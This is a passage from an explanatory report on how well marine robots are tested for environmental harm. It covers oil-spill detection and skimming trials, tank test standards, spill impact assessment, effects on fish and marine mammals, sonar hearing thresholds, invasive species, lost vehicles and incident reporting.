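Companies can test a hull-cleaning robot on any fouled ship whose owner agrees, but they can't arrange an oil spill to test a spill robot. Developers of spill robots therefore do most of their tests in tanks, in clean water, or with dye instead of oil. These tests can show whether a robot finds or collects oil, but they show much less about whether using it leaves the sea in a better state, which is what matters in a real spill.

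### Finding oil under water and ice

Aircraft and satellites can spot floating oil but are little help when oil sinks or lies under ice. AUVs can search in both places. In *Detecting Oil Under Ice and On the Seafloor*, McCourt, McNeil and colleagues (2025) tested five sensors that an AUV could carry. One was a fluorometer, which shines ultraviolet light into the water and measures the glow from oil compounds. The team pulled the sensors on a cart beneath an ice sheet in a US Army test tank. An echosounder could tell oil from ice there if the oil was more than about a centimetre thick.

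In June 2024 the team moved to Ohmsett, a US government test tank in New Jersey, and laid 12 shallow pans on the bottom. Eight held heavy oil, roofing tar or the residue of burned crude, and four were clean. An ROV passed over them, and a simple program compared the sonar echoes from the middle of each pan with those from the sand around it. The program found the oil in seven of the eight pans and missed one in which a thin layer of sand covered the tar. It correctly reported no oil in three of the four clean pans. A caption lists the fourth among the pans where it found oil, which may be a false alarm or an error in the caption. Either way, four clean pans are too few to estimate the false alarm rate.

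The AUV could not steer itself in the tank, perhaps because the steel there disturbed its compass, so the team towed it behind an inflatable dinghy. The trial therefore tested the sensors but not autonomous searching. The fluorometer's readings peaked above 25 micrograms per litre on the towed AUV but at only about 10 on the ROV. McCourt and colleagues suggest that the ROV's thrusters may have pushed the oily water away from the sensor.

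At sea, a long-range AUV scanned a whole simulated spill in several hours and surfaced every few minutes to send its data, according to Marine Technology News' *LRAUV*. The simulation used harmless dye, so it tested whether the vehicle could map a plume but not whether it could detect oil that has sunk or stuck to ice. The Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution has also tested two AUVs with the US Coast Guard off Santa Barbara, California, where oil seeps naturally from the seabed (WHOI).

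### Burning and collecting oil at the surface

*Remotely Operated Surface Vessel for Oil Spill Response* (Pegau and Thornton, 2025) describes two prototype USVs built from jet skis. One carries gas sensors and cameras for tracking a slick. The other carries gelled petrol to light the slick and a herder, a chemical that makes a thin slick contract until it is thick enough to burn.

In June 2023 the team tested the burning version in a shallow freshwater basin in Alaska. They poured 37 litres of crude oil into a square frame five metres on each side, forming a layer about 1.5 millimetres thick. The vehicle circled the frame, releasing herder to contract the slick. The team then lowered the frame, and the vehicle ignited the oil. It lit five slicks in four days, and a typical burn lasted a minute. In one test a part on a circuit board failed, and the team had to clean up the unburned oil. They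 did not measure how efficiently the oil burned.

Two months later, off Galveston, Texas, the vehicle followed programmed routes and responded to commands sent by satellite from an operator in Oklahoma. Pegau and Thornton recommend further tests in a wider range of sea conditions and near real oil. The American offshore regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, is paying for that work and expects it to finish by September 2028, according to its *Remotely Operated Surface Vehicle (ROSV) Mission Advancement Field Test & Evaluation*. Towing a boom would require finer control than these trials did, because oil escapes under a boom that moves too fast.

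Robotic skimmers are also at an early stage. *NAVFAC Mid-Atlantic Tests Smart Skimmer Tech to Enhance Navy's Oil Spill Response* (Todd, 2025) describes a small remote-controlled skimmer that the US Navy was testing at Norfolk, Virginia, in July 2025. Its rotating drums lift oil off the surface with less than 1 per cent water, and it returns to shore by itself. It can move under piers and around moored ships, but it holds only about 11 gallons (42 litres), so collecting one cubic metre of oil would take 24 trips. That may be enough for a leak at a pier, but not for a tanker spill. Todd reports no measurements of its effects on wildlife.

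Larger machines have had more limited trials. MarineLink's *Sea Machines Demonstrates Autonomous Spill-Response Vessel* describes a 2019 demonstration at Portland, Maine, in which an operator on shore commanded a full-size skimmer boat. UST Media reported that such a boat normally needs two workers and that early trials kept one person on deck to intervene. Petroleum News' *BSEE funds submersible oil skimmer tests* describes a prototype for oil among ice, in which three ROVs carry a drum skimmer below the surface.

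### How a test tank measures a skimmer

The Ohmsett tank is 203 metres long, 20 metres wide and 2.4 metres deep. It holds salt water, makes waves up to 0.75 metres high, and has a moving bridge that tows equipment through real oil. Until recently the main standard test covered only stationary skimmers, which Ohmsett (2025) considers inadequate for the changing conditions of a real spill. *Development of an Advancing Skimmer Test Protocol* (Potter, Cooper and McCourt, 2024) presents a test for skimmers that move through the water. That test became the basis of ASTM International's *Standard Guide for Testing Advancing Skimming Systems* (2024).

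The crew spreads oil in front of the skimmer at a rate that depends on the width it sweeps, its speed and the thickness of the slick:

oil per hour = width × speed × thickness × 3,600 seconds

A skimmer that sweeps 3 metres at 0.4 metres a second, through a slick 2.5 millimetres thick, meets 10.8 cubic metres of oil an hour. Once it is working steadily, the crew diverts what it collects into a measuring tank for at least 30 seconds. They let the fluid stand for at least half an hour, drain the water from the bottom, and send a sample of the rest to a laboratory to find how much water is still mixed into the oil. The crew can then calculate the two main measures:

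throughput efficiency = oil collected / oil encountered

recovery efficiency = oil collected / total fluid collected

Suppose a skimmer meets 10 cubic metres of oil and collects 14 cubic metres of fluid, of which 7 are oil. Its throughput efficiency is 70 per cent and its recovery efficiency is 50 per cent. A buyer needs both figures, because poor throughput leaves oil in the sea and poor recovery fills the storage tanks with water, so the skimmer has to return to port sooner. The Navy's skimmer has a recovery efficiency above 99 per cent if it really takes in so little water, but it could still leave most of a slick behind.

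Potter and colleagues accept that a skimmer may perform better in a tank than at a real spill, because the slick may be thicker and the runs are short. An earlier contest at Ohmsett used a layer 25 millimetres thick, ten times the thickness in the new test. A skimmer can be towed at full speed there for about 150 metres, which takes just over six minutes at 0.4 metres a second, but seaweed or rubbish might take hours to clog it.

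Neither measure covers harm to wildlife. In the example, 3 cubic metres of oil stay in the sea. The throughput efficiency would be the same whether that oil floated behind the skimmer, where another vessel could collect it, or hung in the water as droplets that fish larvae absorb. The skimmer also took in 7 cubic metres of water along with anything living in it. Two machines could both score 70 and 50 per cent even if one killed every larva and the other returned them alive. Potter and colleagues ask testers to report detailed results for oil and water, but not for animals.

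Ohmsett could close part of this gap with equipment it has already tested. According to its newsletter, BSEE researchers towed instruments for measuring oil droplets through the tank, focusing on depths of 1 to 5 metres. Towing them behind a skimmer would show how much oil the skimmer drives down. Bycatch is harder to test without live animals, but floating models of young turtles would at least show whether a skimmer pulls them in.

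### Reducing the total harm

A comparative standard of harmlessness suits an oil spill best, because the spill has already disturbed the sea. A robot that kills some fish larvae may be worth using if it keeps oil out of a marsh. The response should prevent more damage than it causes. This rule is more practical than the advice in the National Academies' *Oil in the Sea IV* (2023) that response techniques "should do no further harm", because almost any response does some harm.

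This excuse applies only during a spill. Response robots probably spend most of their operating time on drills and patrols, when there is no oil damage to prevent. During drills and patrols, an operator should have to meet the same standard as the owner of any other marine robot.

Responders compare their options through net environmental benefit analysis. The oil industry now prefers the name "spill impact mitigation assessment", because the comparison also includes livelihoods and culture. IPIECA-API-IOGP's *Guidelines on implementing spill impact mitigation assessment (SIMA)* (2017), an industry guide, divides it into four stages:

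1. Gather data on the oil, where it is likely to drift, what lies in its path and which responses are feasible.
2. Predict the damage if nobody intervenes, then estimate how each response would change it.
3. Weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each response, ideally with the people who would have to live with the results.
4. Choose the response, or combination of responses, that does the least damage overall and allows the quickest recovery.

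Suppose a ship leaks crude oil a few kilometres from a salt marsh. Crews with ordinary skimmers could arrive by the next morning, while robotic skimmers stationed nearby could start within hours. The figures in the table are all invented, and the total damage without a response is set at 100 points. The table is a simplified version of a matrix described in Cramer's *Introducing Spill Impact Mitigation Assessment SIMA*. That matrix lists each resource at risk, how badly the spill would affect it and how far each response would change that.

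| Source of damage | No response | Conventional recovery | Robot recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil reaching the marsh | 50 | 40 | 35 |
| Oil on seabirds | 30 | 26 | 24 |
| Oil mixed into the water | 20 | 20 | 22 |
| Noise, trampling and collisions from the response | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 92 | 84 |

The improvements are modest because mechanical recovery typically removes at most 10 per cent of oil spilled in the open ocean, according to the National Academies' *The Use of Dispersants in Marine Oil Spill Response* (2020). It can remove more elsewhere. The robots do best in this example because they start sooner, even though their thrusters mix a little more oil into the water.

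That result depends on the assumptions. If the robots' sensors miss a large patch of oil that a crew would have seen, the damage to the marsh rises from 35 points to 48 and the robots' total rises to 97, which is worse than conventional recovery. If the probability of missing the patch is p, the expected total is 84 + 13p, so the robots are the better choice on average as long as p is below about 62 per cent. If they missed the patch and also mixed much more oil into the water, raising the damage there from 22 points to 30, their total would be 105, which is worse than doing nothing.

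People may also disagree about what matters most. Someone who fishes for a living might give oil in the water more weight than the table does, but conventional recovery would come out ahead of the robots only if that weight were more than five times as large. This makes the result more trustworthy than one that depends on a single contested score.

The scores are still judgements, and the industry guide describes the method as qualitative. The guide also says companies can use the method to dispute a government's prescribed response. This may sometimes protect the environment, but it means the person filling in the table may benefit from a particular result. Because there is little time to argue while oil is drifting ashore, the guide allows a shorter version that relies mostly on expert opinion. ASTM International (2024) advises doing the analysis during contingency planning, so a port considering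 robots could ask biologists and fishers to challenge the scores well before any spill.

### How a robot could make a spill worse

Missed oil may do the most damage, because other responders use the robot's map to decide where to work. If an AUV reports that the seabed is clean where a little sand covers oil, as the program at Ohmsett did with one pan, responders may reopen a shellfish bed too early. The operator should report which areas the robot searched and how well its sensors worked there, so that responders don't treat a failure to find oil as proof that none is present.

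Thrusters and propellers can also drive floating oil down into the water. To meet 10 cubic metres of oil in a slick 2.5 millimetres thick, a skimmer 3 metres wide has to travel about 1,330 metres. Suppose it misses 3 cubic metres and churns a tenth of that into the top 2 metres of water along its path. The concentration would be

0.3 m³ of oil / (1,330 × 3 × 2) m³ of water ≈ 38 parts per million

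That is within the range of 10 to 50 parts per million that the National Academies give for oil in the water just after responders treat a slick with dispersants, chemicals that break oil into small droplets. A propeller would probably make larger droplets, which rise back to the surface sooner, but confirming this would mean measuring them, and the standard skimmer test does not require that.

Small robots can also reach places that ships cannot. The jet-ski vehicle needs only 30 centimetres of water, so it could enter a marsh creek and push oil in among the plants. Its top speed is 25 metres a second, about 50 knots, which gives a turtle or a diving bird very little time to move. Lower speed limits near the shore would reduce both risks and slow the response only slightly, because the vehicle saves most of its time on the long run out to the spill.

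Cleaning a shoreline can do more damage than leaving it alone. Taylor's industry guide quotes NOAA's conclusion that excavating and washing one oiled shoreline offered no net environmental benefit and might make the injury worse. Even if a robot made such work cheaper or safer for people, the work would not be better for the shore.

Finally, a robot can carry oil away on its hull. A film 0.1 millimetres thick on 3.6 square metres of hull contains only 0.36 litres, but if it washed off in a clean harbour, it could spread into a sheen 0.1 micrometres thick covering about 3,600 square metres. Washing the robot inside a boom before it leaves the area would prevent this if the crew collects the wash water.

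### Toxicity tests for herders and dispersants

A robot that applies a herder or dispersant deliberately adds a chemical to the sea, so the chemical needs its own tests. Laboratories usually keep small fish or shrimp in several concentrations of the product for two to four days and estimate the concentration that kills half of them, called the LC50. A higher LC50 means a less toxic product. Because the LC50 is not a safe level, regulators often divide it by 100 or more to allow for sensitive species and for harm short of death.

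They must then compare that lower figure with the concentration animals would encounter, which depends heavily on mixing. In the Alaskan trial, the vehicle released about 3 millilitres of herder per metre, or roughly 60 millilitres on one trip around the frame. The concentration would be 24 parts per million if that amount mixed into the top 10 centimetres of water inside the frame, but about 7 parts per billion, more than 3,000 times lower, if it mixed through the whole basin. If the LC50 for shrimp were 10 parts per million, the higher concentration could kill most of them and the lower would probably do no harm. Pegau and Thornton were testing the vehicle and report no toxicity data for the herder.

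Tests on shrimp and small fish also leave out some of the animals at risk. Herders work at the surface, where many fish eggs float and seabirds rest. Because herders change how oil spreads on water, they might affect the waterproofing of feathers, so laboratories should test that separately.

Laboratories should test oil alone, the dispersant alone and the mixture of the two. The National Academies expect dispersants applied at a leaking well to make the surrounding water more toxic for a time, because they break the oil into small droplets that animals absorb more easily. Testing only the dispersant would miss this effect. For robots that burn oil, laboratories should also test the residue on seabed animals, since residue can sink.

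Autonomy adds the risk of a large accidental dose. The jet-ski vehicle's 30-litre herder tank holds about 500 times as much as the vehicle used on one trip around the frame. If a valve stuck open while the vehicle was out of contact, the whole tank could empty in one place. The assurance case should cover the effects of releasing a full tank as well as the intended dose. A simple timer that closes the valve would make the accident less likely.

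### Why evidence from the sea is scarce

Marine Link reported in 2018 that many countries prohibit testing equipment with oil in open water. BSEE plans to take the jet-ski vehicle to natural seeps off Santa Barbara, and possibly to a controlled release at Cedre, a French spill research centre. Seeps provide real oil without a deliberate spill, but the animals there may already be used to it, so seeps are better for testing sensors than for studying harm. McCourt and colleagues suggest dyed vegetable oil for trials under ice, which resembles crude closely enough for some sensors but could not show how toxic crude would be.

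Tanks differ from the sea in ways that can make a robot look better or worse. Ohmsett's filtered water gives cameras a clear view, and its pale floor makes dark oil stand out. But its hard walls reflect sonar, and oil left over from earlier tests can keep a fluorometer from detecting a small leak. A tank also has no marsh, seabirds or food web, so a test there cannot show how an ecosystem recovers.

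Real spills make poor experiments. A before-after-control-impact study needs counts from before the work, and nobody knows where the next spill will be. The oil and the response arrive within days of each other, so their effects are hard to separate. Responders also send most of their equipment to the worst places, so the areas with the most robots may end up with the most dead animals even if every robot helped. The National Academies note that opportunities to compare the environmental effects of different responses are rare, and that responders often rely on computer models instead.

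Some of this can be fixed in advance. Ports and oil terminals could pay for regular counts of animals on nearby shores, where spills are more likely. After a spill, responders could leave a few small stretches of oiled shore untreated, if the regulator accepts the extra damage, and compare them with similar stretches where robots or crews worked. Each robot should also record its position, speed and any chemical it releases, so that biologists can match what they find to what the robot did there.

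## Evidence from robots already at sea

Survey robots have worked at sea for decades, so their records could reveal harms that tank tests and short trials, which last days or weeks, would miss. But hardly anyone has kept records to look for such harms. Many of the best measurements come from biologists who wanted to know whether robots used to count fish scare them off or attract them.

In the table below, "measured" means someone recorded an effect systematically, "anecdotal" means someone saw it happen once or a few times, and "inferred" means people expect it from what they know about the machines and the animals.

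| Harm pathway | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance of fish | Films and sonar images of fish as robots pass | Measured, but only over minutes |
| Disturbance of marine mammals | Sightings of sea lions and a whale near small ROVs | Anecdotal |
| Hearing damage | Calculations from the loudness of sonar and the hearing of each species | Inferred |
| Carried organisms | Live limpets that travelled on a crewed submersible | Anecdotal |
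| Lost vehicles | Operators' fault histories, combined with expert judgement | Partly measured; effects on wildlife inferred |
| Leaks | The fluids and batteries that robots carry | Inferred |
| Collisions and entanglement | Isolated encounters and expert opinion | Anecdotal |

### How fish react to a passing robot

The reactions depend heavily on the species. Campbell, Huddleston and colleagues, in *Assessment of attraction and avoidance behaviors of fish*, set cameras on the seabed off Florida in 2014 and 2015, then sent an AUV, an ROV and a towed camera vehicle past them. They recorded 389 passes and sorted the fish into five groups:

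| Fish | Usual reaction |
|---|---|
| Jacks and mackerels | Swam towards the vehicles |
| Groupers and wrasses | Chased the vehicles briefly, then fell behind |
| Snappers and porgies | Fled sideways |
| Damselfish and jawfish | Hid in gaps in the reef |
| Filefish, butterflyfish and sand perch | Stayed, but became more active |

Jacks and mackerels gathered when the AUV or ROV was about 10 metres away, and when the faster towed vehicle was about 50 metres away. Vehicles that travelled slowly and well above the bottom generally caused weaker reactions. But the three vehicles did not all work at the same sites, so the comparison is rough. The team also analysed only about a minute of film on either side of each pass. Snappers and porgies did not return in the minute after the ROV passed, and that film does not show whether they came back soon afterwards or stayed away all day.

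A robot that attracts large predators while small fish are hiding might also change how well either group feeds, but the team did not measure this.

Cai, Jezequel and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Minimizing Disturbance of Marine Animals to Underwater Vehicles*, did a similar experiment on coral reefs in the US Virgin Islands, with a robot that a pilot mostly steered by hand. They analysed 46 of nearly 200 passes, at three sites. Murky water, bad light or too few fish spoiled many of the others. At all three sites, the fish moved closer to the coral as the robot passed. At one site, the reaction was strongest when the robot flew lower than 1.6 metres, and weaker but still visible between 1.6 and 4.5 metres.

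The team compared each pass with a picture taken while the robot waited four metres away. If fish still react to a robot at that distance, the comparison understates the effect. The statistical tests also treated each fish as independent, although fish in the same picture react to one another, so the results look more certain than they are.

Cai and colleagues also propose a way to turn such observations into an operating limit. They describe a fish's distance from shelter, f, by a curve that depends on the robot's distance, x:

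f(x) = H + (C − H) / (1 + e^(−k(x − x₀)))

C is the fish's usual distance from shelter, H is its distance when hiding, x₀ is the robot's distance when the fish is halfway between the two, and k sets how abrupt the change is. Suppose the fish usually feed 60 centimetres from the coral and hide at 20, with x₀ at 3 metres and k at 2 per metre. If the operator wants the fish to stay at nine tenths of their usual distance from the coral, the robot has to keep about 3.9 metres away. The team could not yet measure the robot's distance precisely enough to do this with real fish.

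Deep-sea fish also react to underwater vehicles. In *Deep-Sea Fish Behavioral Responses to Underwater Vehicles*, Uiblein studied films of 501 fish in the North Atlantic, taken by three ROVs and a crewed submersible. On average, 44 per cent of the fish reacted, nearly always by trying to get away. On two ROV dives, at most about a fifth of roundnose grenadiers seemed undisturbed. The cameras were on the vehicles, so they would have missed any fish that fled before coming into view. In one area, 35 per cent of codling reacted to an ROV and none reacted to the crewed submersible, so an uncrewed vehicle does not necessarily disturb fish less than a crewed one.

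### What the fish are reacting to

Designers could reduce the disturbance if they knew its cause. Two teams have looked for the cause in Norwegian salmon farms. For *Salmon behavioural response to robots in an aquaculture sea cage* (2020), Kruusmaa, Gkliva and colleagues put two robots and a diver into a cage of 188,000 salmon. The fish avoided the diver most. They stayed 1.09 metres from a 90-kilogram ROV with thrusters and 0.5 to 0.7 metres from an 18-kilogram robot with flippers. Switching off the ROV's thrusters made no significant difference, so the fish may have been avoiding its size or shape more than its noise or wash.

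In *Avoidance behaviours of farmed Atlantic salmon* (2025), Zhang, Bloecher and colleagues played one-minute tones to salmon at about 180 decibels, measured one metre from the speaker. The fish moved away from a 400-hertz tone, increasing their distance by 28 per cent in one pen and 12 per cent in another, and returned when it stopped. Tones at 100, 200, 600 and 1,000 hertz had no clear effect. Zhang and colleagues cite measurements of a standard ROV whose motors were noisy at 400 to 500 hertz, so different motors might disturb salmon less. But farmed salmon often have damaged hearing, and the tones were far louder than the usual noise at fish farms. The result is a reason to test quieter motors on wild fish, but does not show which frequencies are safe for them.

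Fish also vary in how they respond to light. Zhang and colleagues found that salmon moved towards a lamp at a depth of 8 metres and away from one at 12 metres. Ryer, Stoner and colleagues (2009) found in *Effects of simulated underwater vehicle lighting* that an approaching light drove off sablefish, while Pacific halibut and lingcod usually stayed still. A fish that stays still may be calm or relying on camouflage, and the two look the same on camera.

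None of these studies lasted long enough to show whether the disturbance affects growth, breeding or survival. A survey robot that sends a fish into hiding for a minute once a year probably does it no harm. If a harvesting robot passed every ten minutes, the same reaction would take up a tenth of the fish's day. The fish might get used to the robot. Cai and colleagues suggest habituation as one reason fish reacted less strongly at a reef popular with tourists. A study of a resident robot would need to follow the same fish for months.

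### Marine mammals near small ROVs

There is much less evidence on mammals. *Bot Meets Whale* (Thaler, Parsons and colleagues, 2019) describes sea lions investigating a small ROV off California, and a blue whale that approached a stationary ROV and swam past. These sightings show that some mammals approach robots, but not how many others leave before anyone sees them.

The paper's guidance comes from six specialists, who rated possible harms in two rounds of surveys and then discussed the results. They thought collisions and tangled tethers were the most likely kinds of contact, and that entanglement was more likely than a collision to injure an animal. They recommend that operators:

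1. Learn how robots can disturb marine mammals, with makers supplying the information.
2. Keep track of the robot, its tether and any animals nearby.
3. Stay 50 to 100 metres away, and never touch an animal on purpose.
4. Use one robot's video in place of many boats or divers.
5. Keep robots out of places where mammals gather, feed or nurse their young.

If a mammal approaches, the pilot should check that the tether is out of the animal's way, then stop the thrusters or gently remove the robot. *Bot Meets Whale* says this advice is untested expert consensus. Two of the six specialists worked under contract for OpenROV, a maker of small ROVs.

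The distance rule is hard to follow. If underwater visibility is 10 metres, the pilot cannot see a seal 50 metres from the robot and needs a lookout on the boat, who can see only animals at the surface. An AUV would have to recognise the animal and stop by itself.

### Sonar and hearing thresholds

Operators can calculate the risk of hearing damage from sonar without waiting for an accident. The first step is to estimate the sound that reaches the animal. Under spherical spreading, in which sound travels out equally in all directions,

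received level = source level − 20 log₁₀(distance in metres)

A source of 180 decibels at 1 metre therefore falls to about 140 decibels at 100 metres. These are underwater decibels, which use a different reference pressure from decibels in air. Seawater also absorbs high-pitched sound, so the level from a high-frequency sonar would be somewhat lower than this estimate. In shallow water, reflections from the surface and seabed can make the level higher.

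Duration matters as well as loudness, so assessors calculate the total exposure:

exposure = received level + 10 log₁₀(seconds of sound)

They also adjust for how well each group of animals hears the frequency in question. The US National Marine Fisheries Service revised its thresholds in 2024. For sonar and other sounds it classes as non-impulsive, they are:

| Animals | Temporary hearing loss begins, decibels | Hearing injury begins, decibels |
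|---|---|---|
| Baleen whales | 177 | 197 |
| Most dolphins and toothed whales | 181 | 201 |
| Porpoises and a few similar species | 161 | 181 |
| True seals | 175 | 195 |
| Sea lions and fur seals | 179 | 199 |

Suppose a porpoise spends an hour 100 metres from the 180-decibel source, and the sound is at the pitch it hears best. If the sound is continuous, the exposure is 140 + 35.6, or about 176 decibels, which is enough to cause temporary hearing loss but not injury. If the sonar sends short pulses that fill 1 per cent of the time, the exposure is 20 decibels lower and below both thresholds. The porpoise would then have to stay within about 54 metres for an hour to suffer temporary hearing loss. A sonar 20 decibels louder would extend that range to about 540 metres.

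Byford and Rushton, in *Development of Environmental Mitigation Measures for the Sound Sources*, describe how Britain's Ministry of Defence applies this kind of calculation. The Royal Navy works out a "stand-off range", within which a sonar could damage hearing. The crew then checks the water around the ship, using lookouts or underwater microphones, and turns the sonar down or off if a whale comes too close. The AUVs that the ministry was buying mostly carry higher-pitched sonars than its warships, so the dangerous range should be shorter, but nobody is there to watch it. Byford and Rushton found that Britain's conservation agencies had not suggested any effective way to protect mammals from sonar on uncrewed vehicles. The ministry was considering keeping AUVs away from sensitive areas in certain seasons, and had not finished calculating the stand-off ranges.

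An AUV could listen for whales and dolphins with its own microphone and switch off its sonar when it detects one. This would protect only animals that were calling, and the robot's noise could hide faint calls.

Staying below the hearing thresholds does not rule out harm, because mammals also change their behaviour in response to much quieter sound. Byford and Rushton note that beaked whales can suffer physical damage when a noise disrupts their dives, possibly because gas bubbles form in their tissues. ECO Magazine's *Dolphins Sense Sonar at Much Lower Levels Than Predicted* reports an experiment in which biologists exposed some of 34 groups of dolphins to military sonar and left others as controls. The dolphins reacted at far lower levels than scientists had predicted. Military sonar is a poor proxy for a small robot's echosounder, but the same kind of experiment would work for robots.

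An animal's reaction is not necessarily a sign of harm. DOSITS's *Tutorial*, an educational guide to sound in the sea, gives the example of humpback whales that dived for slightly longer when scientists played low-frequency sound, but stayed within the natural range. Southall (2021) proposes scoring reactions by their likely effect on survival, growth and reproduction. That is the right aim, but nobody has the data to score reactions for most species near robots.

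### Robots as carriers of invasive species

A robot can pick up larvae, spores or scraps of seaweed at one site and release them alive at another. Thaler, Freitag and colleagues (2015), in *Robots as vectors for marine invasions*, argue that small ROVs are a particular risk because they are cheap, numerous and light enough to take on a plane. One had already dived in Greenland, Cuba, California and Papua New Guinea. They give five guidelines:

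1. Teach users how invasions happen and what damage they do.
2. Inspect the robot before and after every dive, especially its seals and motors.
3. Soak it in fresh water for 24 hours before an expedition and rinse it after each dive.
4. Soak it in dilute bleach for up to 15 minutes before moving it to another site.
5. Move robots between ecosystems as little as possible, ideally keeping each robot in one place.

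There appears to be no confirmed case of a robot starting a species invasion. The closest documented case involved a crewed research submersible, Alvin, which carried limpets 635 kilometres between deep-sea sites in the Pacific. Scientists have also suggested, but not proved, that research submersibles spread a fungal infection among deep-sea mussels. Thaler and colleagues knew of no invasion traced to a research submersible. Four years later, *Bot Meets Whale* still described small ROVs only as potential carriers.

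A lack of invasions traced to robots would be weak evidence of safety. By the time biologists notice an invasive species, it may have been spreading for years, and several ships, divers and robots may have visited the site. Research submersibles also get unusually thorough inspections. Like a ship's hull, a robot that stays in the water for months gathers far more growth than one that comes out after each dive.

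The fifth guideline is the most reliable, since no cleaning method removes everything. It is also easy for a shellfish company to follow if it gives each bay its own robots. The bleach soak is less practical for bigger machines. A 500-litre bath, large enough for a mid-sized ROV, would need almost 4 litres of household bleach to reach the recommended strength. The crew would then have to dispose of the solution on land, because it is meant to kill marine life.

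### Lost vehicles

Operators are less likely to overlook the loss of a vehicle than any other incident, so the best early work on reliability was about losses. In February 2005 the British research AUV Autosub2 disappeared beneath the Fimbul Ice Shelf in Antarctica, where it could not surface. Before its successor, Autosub3, went under the ice, engineers listed the faults from its earlier missions and asked specialists how likely each fault was to cause the loss of the vehicle in open water, near a coast, under sea ice and under an ice shelf. Autosub3 then completed several missions beneath Pine Island Glacier in 2009.

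The method is useful because a vehicle has many minor faults for each total loss. Suppose a fault occurs on 1 mission in 20, and the specialists think it would cause a loss 2 per cent of the time in open water and 40 per cent of the time under ice. It then adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk of losing the vehicle on an open-water mission and 2 percentage points on a mission under ice. The fault rate is measured, but the chance that the fault causes a loss is the specialists' opinion. Biologists could use the same list of faults to judge how often each one would damage eelgrass or a reef.

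Loss rates per mission are easy to misread because missions vary so much in length. An operator that loses 1 in 20 gliders on 100-day missions has one loss for every 2,000 days at sea. An operator that loses 1 in 200 inspection robots on one-day missions has one for every 200 days, so it loses robots ten times as often per day at sea.

Even a low loss rate can mean many lost robots across a large fleet. At 0.5 per cent per mission, an operator would lose two vehicles on average in 400 missions, with an 87 per cent chance of losing at least one. Fifty harvesting robots that each make one trip a day would complete 400 missions in eight days. In a season of 200 days they would make 10,000 trips, and the operator would lose 50 robots on average, as many as it started with. To lose no more than one a season on average, it would need a loss rate of no more than 1 in 10,000 trips. By the 3/n rule,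 showing this would take about 30,000 trips without a loss, or three seasons.

A crew could probably recover most robots that failed in a shallow bay, so fewer would be left behind. But fifty wrecks as heavy as the larger robot in the salmon experiment would add up to 4.5 tonnes of metal, plastic and batteries. Plastic parts slowly break into fragments, and seawater that gets into a battery can release metals and other chemicals. Any estimate of how much this harms nearby animals is an inference. Biologists could find out by comparing mud from around a few known wrecks with mud from farther away.

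### Leaks and collisions

Slow leaks may release more fluid than the rare loss of a whole vehicle. Many underwater machines contain oil, either to power hydraulic tools or to keep seawater out of motors. A seal that loses one drop a minute releases about 70 millilitres a day, which a technician might not notice on a robot that comes ashore every evening. On a robot that stays at sea all year, the same leak would release about 26 litres. Operators could measure such leaks cheaply by recording how much oil they add and drain at each service, which would move this pathway from "inferred" to "measured" more easily than most others.

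Large animals initiated some of their recorded contact with robots. In 2013, white sharks bit an AUV that was following tagged sharks off Guadalupe Island, Mexico. *Bot Meets Whale* predicts that a small ROV would do little damage to a whale in a collision, because the whale is so much heavier. That reasoning does not apply to larger or faster robots, such as the jet-ski vehicle for oil spills.

Entanglement is harder to dismiss. A loose tether can hold a seal or turtle underwater until it drowns. If the tether breaks, the animal may swim off with a length of it, and the operator may record only a damaged tether.

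### Why service records understate harm

Companies have little reason to publicise incidents, and *Bot Meets Whale* described the small-ROV industry as largely unregulated. An operator may have to report losing a vehicle that could endanger ships, but usually does not have to report crushing a sponge. Most damage also goes unseen. A harvesting robot's camera points at its target, not at the animals behind it, and an AUV may transmit only a short summary of its mission.

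Damage from a robot can also look natural. Storms bury eelgrass and break coral, and a seal that drowned after getting tangled in a cable may wash up weeks later without any sign of the cause. A biologist who finds fewer animals at a site may blame warm water or disease, unless the operator has reported that a robot worked there.

Incident records can miss most harmful events. For example, if people notice 1 harmful event in 10 and report half of those, each event has a 5 per cent chance of being recorded. Five reports would then suggest about 100 events. If 20 events occurred, there would be a 36 per cent chance of no reports, so a regulator would learn almost nothing from a company's truthful statement that it had no recorded incidents.

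A useful incident register would therefore include ordinary missions as well as accidents:

| What to record | Reason |
|---|---|
| Every mission, with its length and area | Gives a rate of incidents, not just a count |
| Depth, habitat, visibility and current | Shows where the robot causes most trouble |
| Robot model, task and software version | Links incidents that share a fault |
| Contact with animals, including near misses | Gives warning before a serious injury |
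| How someone noticed the incident | Helps estimate how many went unnoticed |
| Oil added and parts missing | Reveals slow leaks and lost plastic |
| Earlier work sites and cleaning | Helps trace carried organisms |
| Last position and contents of a lost vehicle | Lets others find the wreck and judge its effects |

Someone also has to check how complete the register is. Biologists could watch a random 1 per cent of a fleet's video. If they found four animals crushed by robots, the whole archive would probably contain about 400, and the operator could compare that figure with the number it had reported. The estimate would be rough and would miss events outside the camera's view.

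### Robots that replace noisier or heavier methods

Better reporting could make robots look worse than the methods they replace simply because nobody watches those methods as closely. Some evidence does favour robots. The salmon at the Norwegian farm avoided a diver more than either robot, and a swimming diver scared them off so quickly that the team told the diver to keep still. Kingma, Sokolova and colleagues (2025) note in *Innovations in marine biodiversity monitoring using small unmanned underwater vehicles* that small ROVs and AUVs can carry out surveys without the large specialised vessels that bigger machines require. That should reduce fuel use, engine noise and cost.

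Less ship noise would benefit marine animals. Forland, Sivle and colleagues (2025), in *Havforskningsinstituttets rådgivning for menneskeskapt støy i havet*, write that noise from ships affects the behaviour of fish, marine mammals and invertebrates, and can drown out sounds that matter to them. According to DOSITS's *Behavioral Changes in Fishes*, survey ships built to make less noise detected more Alaskan pollock than conventional ships, probably because fewer fish avoided them.

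However, the change may help some animals more than others. Forland and colleagues explain that ship noise is strongest below 500 hertz, where fish hear best, while sonars often work above 1,000 hertz, where marine mammals hear better. Replacing a ship with an AUV could therefore reduce the noise that cod hear but expose porpoises to more sonar, unless the ship was already using the same sonar. If a ship carries the AUV to the site and waits for it, most of the engine noise remains.

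Fifty identical robots together emit 17 decibels more sound than one, so a fleet of fifty would emit less sound in total than the ship only if each robot were more than 17 decibels quieter than the ship. The fleet would also spread its sound over a wider area and might stay for months. A fair comparison would require recording sound and counting animals at the site for one full season with the ship and another with the fleet.

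## Permits, certification and staged release

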